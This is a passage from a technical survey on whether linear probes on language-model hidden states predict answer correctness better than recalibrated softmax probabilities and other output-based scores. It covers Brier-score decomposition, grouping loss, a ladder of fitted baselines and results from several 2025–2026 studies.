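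Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained CCPS on a mixture of question-answering datasets and tested it on MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, with four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice MMLU, CCPS had an ECE between 0.058 and 0.065. For Llama 3.1 8B, it had the same AUROC, 0.771, as LitCab, a method that learns a correction to the logits. For Qwen2.5 14B, CCPS reached 0.816 and LitCab 0.653. On open-ended questions, fine-tuning the model to judge its own answers sometimes ranked the answers better than CCPS did.

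None of the baselines fits a curve to the answer's maximum softmax probability (MSP). The temperature-scaling baseline rescales the model's reply to a separate question about whether its answer is correct. The entropy of the original output was consistently among the most influential of the 75 numbers, so a logistic regression on entropy and margin might have achieved part of the improvement.

### Why verbalized confidence is a weak rival

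A probe that beats verbalized confidence may not beat output probabilities. A model can write "90" as its confidence after almost every answer while its token probabilities still separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tested the average probability of the answer's tokens, which had an AUROC of only 0.636 on TriviaQA. But the model had reasoned at length before answering, which can make token probabilities much less informative. When a model answers directly, the MSP or logit entropy could match a probe that easily beats verbalized confidence.

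## How to test whether a recalibrated softmax score explains the probe

A probe can have a better Brier score than the raw maximum softmax probability (MSP) for three reasons. The MSP may be on the wrong scale, which Platt scaling corrects. The rest of the output distribution may contain evidence that the MSP ignores, such as a strong second candidate, which a fitted output baseline can recover. Or the hidden state may contain evidence about correctness that the output lacks. A researcher can measure each effect by fitting a series of predictors to the same labelled answers, giving each predictor more information than the one before.

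### Splitting the advantage

Suppose every answer in a test set has an MSP of 0.9, and 70% of the answers are correct. The Brier score of the raw MSP is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. Recalibration changes every score to 0.7 and lowers the Brier score to 0.21. No function of the MSP can lower it further, because all the answers have the same MSP.

Suppose a feature of the hidden state divides the answers into two equal halves, and that 95% of one half and 45% of the other are correct. Using each half's accuracy as its confidence score lowers the Brier score to 0.1475. Calibration accounts for 0.04 of the improvement, and telling apart answers with the same MSP accounts for the other 0.0625.

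Some of the 0.0625 may be available without the hidden state. Suppose logit entropy also splits the answers in half, agrees with the hidden feature on 80% of them, and adds no information about correctness once the hidden feature is known. Then 85% of the low-entropy answers and 55% of the high-entropy answers are correct.

| Predictor | Scores | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
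| Raw MSP | 0.90 | 0.2500 | 0.765 | 0.500 |
| Recalibrated MSP | 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.611 | 0.500 |
| With entropy | 0.85 or 0.55 | 0.1875 | 0.555 | 0.679 |
| With the hidden feature | 0.95 or 0.45 | 0.1475 | 0.443 | 0.798 |

The probe's total advantage in Brier score is 0.1025. The scale accounts for 0.04 of it, the shape of the output distribution for 0.0225, and the hidden state for the remaining 0.04. Entropy comes before the hidden feature so that any gain they share is attributed to the output, since that gain is available without a probe.

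### Grouping loss

The 0.0625 in the example is *grouping loss*, the error that remains after perfect recalibration because answers with the same score have different chances of being correct. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a way to estimate it. For the Brier score, it is one of two parts of the refinement error from the section on recalibration:

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(s)(1-\pi(s))] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(\pi(s)-\pi(x))^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\pi(x)(1-\pi(x))]}_{\text{irreducible error}}$$

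Here $\pi(s)$ is again the chance that an answer with score $s$ is correct, and $\pi(x)$ is the chance given everything known about case $x$. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. The risk could be 100% in one part of the group and only 20% in another.

For language models, the division between grouping loss and irreducible error depends on what counts as known. If a model always picks its top option, the question and the answer key determine whether it is right. The true chance is then 0 or 1, so all of the refinement error is grouping loss. Nobody can compute $\pi(x)$ in practice, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on grouping loss. They take cases with similar scores, divide them into regions by the network's internal activations, and compare accuracy across regions. Most of their image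 classifiers had substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys and tattoos of familiar objects, and little or none on ordinary test photographs.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied the method to language models. They asked Mistral 7B for people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs, and for its confidence in each answer. They then recalibrated the stated confidence with either one isotonic curve for all questions or a separate curve for each of eight groups. A decision tree formed the groups from the model's top-layer embedding of each question. The table shows the Brier scores, which can exceed 1 here because they evidently add the squared errors for both outcomes.

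| Questions | Raw | One curve | Eight curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth years | 1.502 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| Founders | 1.606 | 0.172 | 0.170 |
| Composers | 1.285 | 0.341 | 0.266 |

A single curve gave almost all of the improvement for birth years and founders. For composers, the groups lowered the Brier score by another 0.075, so the embedding helped separate answers that had the same stated confidence. Chen and colleagues did not fit a baseline to the token probabilities, which might have separated those answers just as well.

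### Comparing decoders of the hidden state and the logits

As the counterexample of Ravulapalli and Chadha in the first section showed, a probe can beat the model's answer even when the logits contain the same information. The inequality given there also applies to predicting whether the chosen answer is correct. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $R$ the final hidden state, $S$ the logits and $m$ the MSP. Then

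$$H(Y \mid R) \le H(Y \mid S) \le H(Y \mid m)$$

The difference between $H(Y \mid m)$ and $H(Y \mid S)$ is how much information about $Y$ the other logits can add to the MSP. The difference between $H(Y \mid S)$ and $H(Y \mid R)$ is how much information about $Y$ is in $R$ but not in the logits.

These entropies are theoretical limits, and an experiment can only measure the log loss of predictors that someone has fitted. For a fitted predictor with input $X$,

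$$\text{expected log loss} = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is large for a badly fitted predictor. The difference between two log losses therefore mixes information with quality of fit, and it can point the wrong way.

Ravulapalli and Chadha ran into this problem when they compared decoders at two stages in the training of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. Each prompt listed six names, each with a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one name's task. They trained one logistic decoder on the final hidden state and another on the logits of the 25 candidate tasks. They used different prompt wordings for training, validation and testing.

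On 193 errors of the fully trained model, the two decoders had practically the same log loss. The logit decoder's was 0.007 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher. On 232 errors at the early stage, the logit decoder's log loss was 1.81 lower. Extra information in the logits can't explain that difference, because the hidden state determines the logits. Both decoders found the correct task about as often as random guessing would (5% for the hidden state and 3% for the logits, against 4% for guessing), so the hidden-state decoder was probably far more overconfident. It had only 20 training examples per task for a hidden state of 2,048 numbers.

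Neither decoder was strong at the late stage either. On the 193 errors, the hidden-state decoder found the correct task 14% of the time and the logit decoder 18%. The correct task was the model's own second choice in 22% of these cases. (Always picking the second choice would be an unfair rival, since it relies on knowing that the first choice is wrong.)

In a further experiment, six models had to follow a variable's value through Python programs. When a model gave a wrong value, a probe found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as the chance baseline. But the probe didn't beat the logits in any model.

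### When the full output determines the hidden state

The full set of logits normally contains all the information in the normalized final hidden state. For example, if that state has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each of the 100,000 logits is a weighted sum of the 4,096 entries. The weights are known, so 4,096 independent logits are enough to solve for every entry.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for probabilities. They subtract a reference token's log-probability from each token's log-probability, which removes the constant the softmax ignores. If the hidden state has *d* entries, *d* of these differences are normally enough to recover it, up to a linear transformation. The method fails if the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix are too similar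 to give independent equations, so they used a random set of tokens with 100 more than the minimum.

The result also covers linear probes. Let $u$ be the normalized final state, $W$ the unembedding matrix and $\ell = Wu$ the logits. For a probe with weights $w$,

$$w^\top u = v^\top \ell \quad\text{whenever}\quad W^\top v = w$$

and such a $v$ exists for every $w$ if $W$ has full column rank. Any linear probe on the normalized final state is then also a linear function of the full set of logits. If it beats a predictor based on output scores, the output as a whole hasn't lost the information. The predictor may have received too few scores, or its fit may be poor.

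A probe on another state can have a real advantage. A probe on the final state before normalization could use the vector's length, which normalization removes. A probe on an earlier layer could use information that later layers overwrite, and a probe on an earlier token position could use information that never reaches the answer's position.

Information can also be present in the logits but hard to decode. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) orders the directions of the hidden state by how much the unembedding matrix amplifies them. If the matrix amplifies one direction a hundred times less than another, a linear decoder of the logits needs weights a hundred times as large to read the weaker direction equally well. The usual penalty on large weights discourages this, and rounding the logits to 16 bits may erase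 the weaker signal.

### How much a few logits retain

Fedzechkina and colleagues asked vision-language models whether an image contained a particular object. They also measured how much is lost by keeping only some of the logits. To do this, they used linear probes to predict other properties of the scene from the hidden states or from the logits of the first answer token. The table gives the accuracies and error for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated images.

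| Probe input | Object's colour (accuracy) | Object's size (accuracy) | Object's position (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.78 |
| 30–40 logits | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| 500–600 logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

The logits for "Yes" and "No" alone seem to contain almost nothing about the object's colour, but thirty to forty logits predict it nearly as accurately as the hidden state does. Reaching similar accuracy for the object's position and the number of other objects takes hundreds of logits. A researcher who compared a hidden-state probe with only the two answer logits would wrongly conclude that the output lacked all this information.

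A gap remains in the last column, where 500–600 logits give an average error of 0.84 objects and the best hidden layer gives 0.60. The paper calls the hidden-state results near-ceiling, but an error of 0.60 objects is a little large for that. The gap could come from the omitted logits or from the choice of layer, since the logits all come from the last layer and the hidden-state probe used whichever layer worked best.

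Many commercial services return only the 20 most probable tokens. Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated this by replacing all the remaining logits with the smallest of those 20. Accuracy for colour dropped to 0.48 even when the probe received 500–600 inputs, most of which were replacement values. A baseline fitted to truncated output can therefore miss a lot of information in the full output. These experiments concern properties of images, so they don't establish how much evidence about correctness survives in the logits.

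### A ladder of fitted models

The full test compares seven predictors on the same answers, with the same labels and the same division into training, validation and test questions.

| Predictor | Input | What an improvement indicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Base rate | None; every answer gets the training accuracy | |
| 2. Raw MSP | MSP, without fitting | Over 1: the raw score is useful as a probability |
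| 3. Platt-scaled MSP | Log-odds of the MSP | Over 2: the scale was wrong |
| 4. Output summary | Log-odds of the MSP, entropy and top-two margin | Over 3: the shape of the distribution helps |
| 5. Logit decoder | Everything in 4, plus many individual logits | Over 4: the summaries miss something in the output |
| 6. Probe | Hidden state | Over 5: the hidden state is the better single source |
| 7. Probe with output scores | Hidden state and everything in 5 | Over 5: the hidden state adds something to the output |

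The raw MSP can do worse than always predicting the base rate. In the earlier example, its Brier score was 0.25, while always predicting 0.7 gave 0.21.

The logit decoder needs the logits sorted by size as inputs, as well as the logits for particular tokens. Suppose the logits for options A to D are 4, 2, 2 and 1 on one question and 2, 4, 2 and 1 on another. The model is equally confident in both answers, but a linear decoder with one weight per letter treats them differently. With sorted logits, the decoder can compute the margin between the largest two. A linear probe on the final state has the same problem, because the MSP is not a linear function of that state. The probe may therefore do worse than the MSP, even though the state determines the MSP.

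For this reason, the main comparison is between predictors 7 and 5. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) recommends this design for probes in general, which means training one probe on the baseline, training another on the baseline and the hidden state together, and subtracting the first result from the second. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. A probe on that representation would score lower than a probe on the word alone, since most words are unambiguous, but the representation still adds information that the word lacks.

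Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested a model that runs the same layers several times for each token. On grade-school mathematics, solution length and the model's token confidence together predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.731. The hidden states alone reached 0.745, a difference of 0.014. Combining all three reached 0.797, so the hidden states added 0.066 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.112). The labels are poor, because many answers were marked wrong only because they hit a length limit. On a new set of problems, doubling the limit raised the share marked correct from 60.6% to 94.2%. The figures still illustrate how much a comparison of predictors 5 and 6 can miss.

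Comparing predictors 7 and 6 tests instead whether the output scores add anything to the probe. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), adding a sentence's log-probability to a hidden-state probe did not consistently improve it, and other probes could partly reconstruct that log-probability from the hidden states. A result like this doesn't show how much, if anything, the hidden state adds to the output scores.

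All the fitted predictors, including the probes, should be recalibrated in the same way on the validation set. Otherwise, a badly scaled probe could have a worse log loss than the softmax score even if it ranks the answers much better. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Platt scaling lowered the probes' average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135. Isotonic regression lowered it only to 0.234, probably because of overfitting.

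### Measuring the differences

Each comparison between two predictors needs a confidence interval for the difference in their scores. The researcher draws whole test questions at random with replacement, scores both predictors on that sample, and records the difference. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the interval.

Comparing the predictors answer by answer matters because both usually do badly on the same answers. Suppose their Brier scores each have a standard error of 0.008, and the correlation between the scores is 0.9. The standard error of the difference is then 0.0036. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.0113, which is large enough to obscure a real improvement of 0.01. However, the standard error of the difference reflects only the choice of test questions. To see whether the result also depends on the training data, the researcher has to refit the predictors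 on several random splits.

A difference can be statistically clear but too small to matter, so *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) set a minimum margin for a useful improvement. Its hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.81 with both a 4-billion- and an 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier given only features of the reasoning text, such as its length and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.78 and 0.77, respectively. For both models, the interval for the difference excluded zero but lay entirely below the margin.

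### Comparing answers with nearly equal scores

Researchers can compare answers with nearly the same MSP as a check that doesn't depend on fitting a combined model. They sort the test answers into narrow MSP bins and calculate the probe's AUROC within each bin. A value above 0.5 means that the probe separates right from wrong answers where the MSP hardly can. Entropy might do so too, so testing whether the probe detects something beyond the output requires repeating the check with bins based on predictor 5's score.

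The same bins give an estimate of grouping loss. Suppose a bin holds 200 answers, 70% of them correct, and the probe's score divides them into two halves of 100 with 80 and 60 correct answers. Both halves differ from the average by 0.1, which suggests a grouping loss of 0.01. But two random halves would also differ a little by chance. Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct for this with the estimate

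$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(\hat\mu_j-\hat c)^2 \;-\; \left[\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\frac{\hat\mu_j(1-\hat\mu_j)}{n_j-1} - \frac{\hat c(1-\hat c)}{n-1}\right]$$

where the bin has $n$ answers and accuracy $\hat c$, and group $j$ has $n_j$ answers and accuracy $\hat\mu_j$. For the 200 answers, the corrected estimate is 0.009. If the bin held only 20 answers, with 8 of 10 correct in one half and 6 of 10 in the other, the uncorrected estimate would still be 0.01, but the corrected one would be −0.001.

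Wide bins also inflate the estimate. If the recalibrated MSP varies evenly from 0.6 to 0.8 within a bin, its variance is 0.0033. A probe that merely reproduces the MSP would share this variation and appear to add new information. In a bin a quarter as wide, the variance is only 0.0002. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest around 15 bins, divided into regions of about a dozen cases each, and subtract an estimate of the variation due to bin width.

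### Interpreting the results

If the Platt-scaled MSP matches the probe on Brier score, log loss and AUROC, there is no sign that the hidden state adds anything, and the scale of the raw MSP explains the original difference. Matching the probe on ECE alone is not enough, as the results of *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* in the first section showed. Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't explain a higher AUROC for the probe.

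Sometimes a simple output score predicts correctness about as well as a probe. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested this on code-generating models. For DiffuCoder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and entropy had 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe had 0.677 and log-probability had 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison used only 19 programming problems, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for either predictor. An interval from −0.05 to 0.05 for the difference means that the experiment couldn't detect a difference of that size, not that the two predictors are equally good.

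If predictor 7 clearly beats predictor 5, the hidden state contains information that the fitted decoder didn't extract from the logits it received. Showing that the output lacks this information would require testing better decoders and more logits. For the normalized final state, the output can't lack the information if the full set of logits determines that state. A researcher can check this case by adding a probe on the normalized final state to the ladder. If only the middle-layer probe beats the logit decoder, later layers may have removed the information or kept it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A probe that beats the decoder could also be detecting difficult questions rather than the model's doubt about its answer, a possibility that a later section examines.

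The probe can also have an advantage because of the kind of predictor each side uses. An encrypted document contains the same information as the original, but a simple classifier can find the topic only in the original. Hewitt and colleagues therefore use the term *usable information* for what a particular family of predictors can extract. The test should compare a neural network on the hidden state with a neural network on the logits, and a linear probe with a linear decoder that also gets the nonlinear summaries. If a linear probe's advantage disappears when both sides use neural networks, the hidden state only made the evidence easier to extract.

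Comparing gains across datasets also requires care. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring a probe's score against a floor, which is what simple inputs can already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction possible from the full input:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg trained a model to combine the results of several noisy studies and probed it for the studies' total precision. When the type of data changed, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. $U$ rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, although the drop in explained variance alone suggested that the model's internal estimate had deteriorated.

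The output-based predictor can serve as a baseline for estimating confidence in a language model's answers, but the best achievable score is unknown. The proportion of correct answers limits the possible improvement. Always predicting that proportion gives a Brier score of 0.21 when 70% of the answers are correct and 0.0475 when 95% are. Lowering these scores by 0.04 would be a good result in the first case and nearly perfect prediction in the second.

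Too few labels usually disadvantage the hidden state, because it has thousands of entries and the output summary has only three. An experiment with 500 labels may therefore miss an advantage that would appear with 10,000. In the image experiments of Fedzechkina and colleagues, accuracy began to level off at around 5,000 training examples. Refitting every predictor on a quarter, a half and all of the training set shows whether the probe is still improving. Having few wrong answers in the test set also makes the estimated gain imprecise. In one of Kirin's experiments on logic questions, adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.141, but there were only about 19 wrong test answers and the interval ran from 0.004 to 0.290. On a larger set of 510 new questions, the gain was 0.095, with an interval from 0.038 to 0.157.

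## What the comparisons of probes with output confidence have found

Published comparisons disagree about whether a probe adds anything to output confidence. For one model, adding hidden states to the maximum softmax probability (MSP) raises the AUROC from 0.650 to 0.829. For another, an output score that needs no training ranks answers better than the probe by 0.101. None of the studies below fits every predictor on the ladder. Two compare the probe only with raw output scores, and three include a recalibrated or fitted output score, so each result depends on the baseline used.

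### Four models on MMLU

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, tested four instruction-tuned models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Their simplest probe is a logistic regression on the hidden states at the answer token, with a penalty that can set weights to exactly zero. A second logistic regression combines the probe's score with the MSP. They also recalibrated the MSP and the probe with isotonic regression.

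| Model | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, probe | AUROC, both | ECE, raw MSP | ECE, recalibrated MSP | ECE, recalibrated probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.805 | 0.811 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.795 | 0.093 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.765 | 0.769 | 0.196 | 0.021 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.827 | 0.829 | 0.258 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

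For Llama and Ministral, the probe alone ranks answers slightly worse than the MSP does, and combining the two improves the AUROC by only 0.002 and 0.004, respectively. On Llama's answers, the probe's scores correlate at 0.92 with the MSP, so the probe has mostly learned to reproduce the MSP.

Before recalibration, the probes had ECEs of 0.029 to 0.038, far lower than those of the raw MSP. After recalibration, the MSP had a slightly lower ECE than the probes for all four models. The probes were therefore better calibrated at first because they had been fitted to labels.

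For Qwen3 8B, the probe ranks answers much better than the MSP, and recalibration can't explain the difference. The recalibrated MSP has the lowest ECE in the table for this model but also the worst AUROC, much like the constant score in the first section.

It is less clear why Qwen's MSP ranks answers so badly. The scores may be saturated. If a model gives every answer an MSP near 1, its ECE is close to its error rate, and Qwen's ECE of 0.258 would be a plausible error rate for a model of this size on MMLU. Rounding to 16 bits would then turn many scores into ties at exactly 1. The probe would still beat the MSP as computed, but computing the MSP from the logits at higher precision might recover part of the ranking. Dakhmouche and colleagues don't report such a test, and they don't fit a predictor to the entropy, the margin or the other logits.

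Their main method is more elaborate than the probe in the table. For each layer, they fit one linear regression to correctly answered questions and another to wrongly answered ones. Both predict how the layer changes the hidden state, given the state before it. For a new question, the method compares how probable the actual change is under each regression:

$$\log\frac{p(h_\ell - h_{\ell-1} \mid h_{\ell-1}, \text{correct})}{p(h_\ell - h_{\ell-1} \mid h_{\ell-1}, \text{wrong})}$$

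A logistic regression then combines these ratios, which are computed separately for each entry of the hidden state. Adding the MSP to this raised the AUROC from 0.8112 to 0.8119 for Llama and from 0.8289 to 0.8291 for Qwen. The plain hidden states perform almost as well.

On open-ended trivia questions, Dakhmouche and colleagues had each model answer and then judge its own answer, and they trained the probe on activations from this process. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.871 to 0.896 across the four models, compared with 0.791 to 0.835 for semantic entropy and 0.744 to 0.827 for P(True). Neither of these other methods was fitted to correctness labels, and the comparison doesn't include the probability of the answer itself.

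### Trajectory features

A probe on one hidden state ignores how the network arrived at it. Eusebi and colleagues instead describe the path by which the feed-forward outputs accumulate. Let $m_\ell$ be the feed-forward output of layer $\ell$ at the last prompt token, and let

$$s_\ell = m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_\ell$$

The sequence $s_1, \dots, s_L$ is the trajectory. It leaves out the attention outputs, so its endpoint $s_L$ is not the final hidden state. For every layer, they compute the following features:

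| Feature | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Relative update size | $\lVert m_\ell\rVert / \mu$, where $\mu$ is the average over layers | Whether the layer makes an unusually large change |
| Path fraction | $\sum_{k\le\ell}\lVert m_k\rVert / \sum_{k\le L}\lVert m_k\rVert$ | How much of the path is complete |
| Consecutive cosine | $\cos(m_{\ell-1}, m_\ell)$ | Whether successive updates point the same way |
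| Update–state alignment | $\cos(m_\ell, s_{\ell-1})$ | Whether the update reinforces the sum so far |
| Direction to endpoint | $\cos(s_\ell, s_L)$ | How closely the sum already points toward its final direction |
| Update to endpoint | $\cos(m_\ell, s_L)$ | Whether the update points toward the endpoint |
| Coherence | $\lVert s_\ell\rVert / \sum_{k\le\ell}\lVert m_k\rVert$ | How straight the path has been |

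Four more features are functions of these cosines, and one of the four is an exact duplicate, which leaves ten distinct numbers per layer.

Suppose a network has two layers, with feed-forward outputs (3, 0) and (0, 4). The path has length 7 and ends at (3, 4), which is 5 from the start, so its coherence is 5/7, or about 0.71. The second update has a cosine of 0.8 with the endpoint. If the second update were (−1, 0) instead, the path would double back and end at (2, 0). Its coherence would be 0.5, and the second update would have a cosine of −1 with the endpoint. Multiplying all the vectors by the same number changes neither the coherence nor the cosines, so both can be compared between models of different sizes.

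The probe is a sparse logistic regression on the features and on each feature multiplied by the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The direction-to-endpoint feature is always 1 at the last layer, so its product with the MSP is the MSP itself. The full probe therefore combines internal features with an output score, and its results can't show how well the internal features perform alone.

### Results on 45 model and dataset pairs

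Eusebi and colleagues tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five datasets, each with 10,000 four-option questions. They fitted a separate probe for each pair of model and dataset and kept 20% of the questions for testing. The full probe had a lower AURC than the raw MSP on 41 of the 45 pairs. The table gives AURC × 100 for five of the models on three datasets. "All hidden states" is a neural network trained on the hidden states of every layer, without the MSP.

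| Model | Dataset | MSP | Trajectory probe with MSP | All hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 50.51 | 28.68 | 29.58 |
| | CosmosQA (reading) | 7.66 | 6.83 | 7.14 |
| | HaluSum (summaries) | 50.92 | 34.38 | 23.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 26.47 | 22.65 | 24.64 |
| | CosmosQA | 3.85 | 3.58 | 3.73 |
| | HaluSum | 42.19 | 21.13 | 13.02 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MMLU | 11.09 | 10.86 | 10.74 |
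| | CosmosQA | 2.40 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| | HaluSum | 26.12 | 9.87 | 6.47 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 7.25 | 5.29 | 5.91 |
| | CosmosQA | 1.85 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| | HaluSum | 25.56 | 8.82 | 5.74 |
| DeepSeek 67B | MMLU | 11.63 | 11.83 | 11.51 |
| | CosmosQA | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| | HaluSum | 31.44 | 11.26 | 8.49 |

Across the full results, the network that uses all hidden states outperforms the raw MSP on 44 of 45 pairs, although it doesn't receive the MSP as an input. The trajectory features without the MSP outperform it on 35 pairs. Six of the ten pairs where they do worse are on CosmosQA, where the MSP already works well.

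The paper also reports that the trajectory probe matches or outperforms the network that uses all hidden states on 24 pairs, but that count evidently includes pairs where the probe is up to one point worse. Its AURC is equal or lower on only 10 pairs, and on HaluSum it is clearly higher for all nine models. Reducing the hidden states to a few geometric features loses useful information there.

The gains over the MSP are largest where the MSP does worst, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This is partly because the gain is the MSP's AURC minus the probe's, so a high AURC for the MSP raises both quantities being correlated. Even two unrelated scores with equally variable AURCs would give a correlation of about 0.7. Models that make few errors also leave little room for improvement. On CosmosQA, the trajectory probe lowers AURC by only 0.79 points compared with Qwen2.5 72B's MSP, but this is a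 43% reduction.

These results compare probes with the raw MSP, not with a recalibrated score or a predictor fitted to the whole output. They also cover only ranking. The paper's title mentions calibrated uncertainty, but the probe was trained with class weighting, so its scores would need recalibration before anyone could treat them as the chance of an error.

### Comparing answers with nearly equal MSP

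Eusebi and colleagues also binned the answers by MSP and computed AUROCs within each bin. Outside the highest-confidence bin, the MSP's AUROC was about 0.5 to 0.6. The probe had a higher AUROC than the MSP in nearly every bin on all five datasets. The difference was largest at medium and high confidence on every dataset except CosmosQA.

The MSP can hardly separate correct answers from wrong ones when their scores are nearly the same. The important result is that the probe could still separate many of them, which recalibrating the MSP wouldn't do.

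Other output scores might distinguish between answers with the same MSP, because the remaining probability can be split among the other options in different ways. But at an MSP of 0.97, the entropy over four options can only range from 0.135 to 0.168 nats. A difference that small could still predict errors, but it makes the probe's gains at high confidence harder to attribute to how probability is distributed over the options. Probabilities over the full vocabulary may provide more information, such as the total probability of the four answer letters.

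To illustrate where the trajectories diverge, Eusebi and colleagues paired correct and wrong answers whose MSPs differed by no more than 0.02. They averaged over the 100 correctly classified pairs with the largest difference in the probe's scores. Because of this selection, the pairs show which features the probe uses when it succeeds but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

The paper's explanation of the errors is also uncertain. It describes errors on HaluSum as premature commitment to an answer, followed by a large late correction. But in the weights it shows for Qwen2.5 14B, pointing toward the endpoint by the middle of the network predicts a correct answer. The evidence that the features help rank answers is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

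### Output confidence ahead of the probe

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found nearly the opposite on 500 TriviaQA questions. They trained logistic probes on hidden states from just before the answer and from its first few tokens. They compared these probes with the probability of the whole answer, adjusted for length but not fitted to any data. The table shows the AUROCs, using the probe's best position and layer.

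| Model | Accuracy | Probe | Output confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | +0.032 |
| Pythia 160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | +0.008 |
| Pythia 410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | −0.043 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | −0.023 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | −0.025 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | −0.101 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | −0.081 |

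Output confidence outperforms probing for all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The paper's text gives gaps of 0.157 and 0.087 for the two largest models, but its table gives 0.101 and 0.081, as above. With 500 questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so the three smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the two larger ones probably aren't.

This is strong evidence against these particular probes, because such comparisons usually favor the probe. The probe learned from labels, and the researchers could choose its best position and layer, while the output score had neither advantage. However, each probe had only about 400 training questions for the 97 to 184 inputs that remained after compressing the hidden states. The study doesn't include a predictor that combines the probe with output confidence, so the hidden states might still have improved on output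 confidence alone.

Roy and colleagues suggest that probes remain useful for flagging a likely error before the model writes anything, which they consider impossible with output-based methods. However, the model computes the distribution over the first answer token in the same pass as the hidden state, so the MSP and entropy of that distribution are available just as early. These scores may be poor predictors of whether an answer with many tokens is correct, but a fair test of the probe's early warnings would compare it with them.

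### A fitted entropy baseline

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) makes the most careful comparison of probes with a fitted output score. It tests whether irrelevant details in a physics problem change a model's confidence in the correct answer, rather than whether the model answers correctly. In one problem, the model must calculate an object's kinetic energy from its mass and speed, and the text also mentions the laboratory's floor area. The problem's four versions differ only in the floor area. Qwen2.5 7B answers all four correctly, but its log-probability for the correct answer is 1.03 nats lower in the last version than in the first.

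A family of four problems counts as sensitive if the log-probability falls by at least 0.5 nats from the first version to any other. Before the model answers, a probe predicts from its hidden states whether the family is sensitive. The probe is compared mainly with a classifier that is trained on the same labels but takes the entropy of the next-token distribution as its input. The comparison covers 135 families, 70 of them sensitive.

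| Predictor | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the prompt | 0.651 | |
| Fitted entropy | 0.727 | 0.214 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.760 | 0.204 |
| Nine measurements without hidden states | 0.705 | 0.229 |
| The nine measurements plus hidden states | 0.772 | |

The nine measurements include entropy, the answer's log-probability and the length of the prompt. The probe's AUROC exceeds that of fitted entropy by 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). Adding hidden states to the nine measurements improves their AUROC by 0.067 (interval −0.001 to 0.137). These intervals are too wide to establish whether the hidden states have an advantage, which could be substantial.

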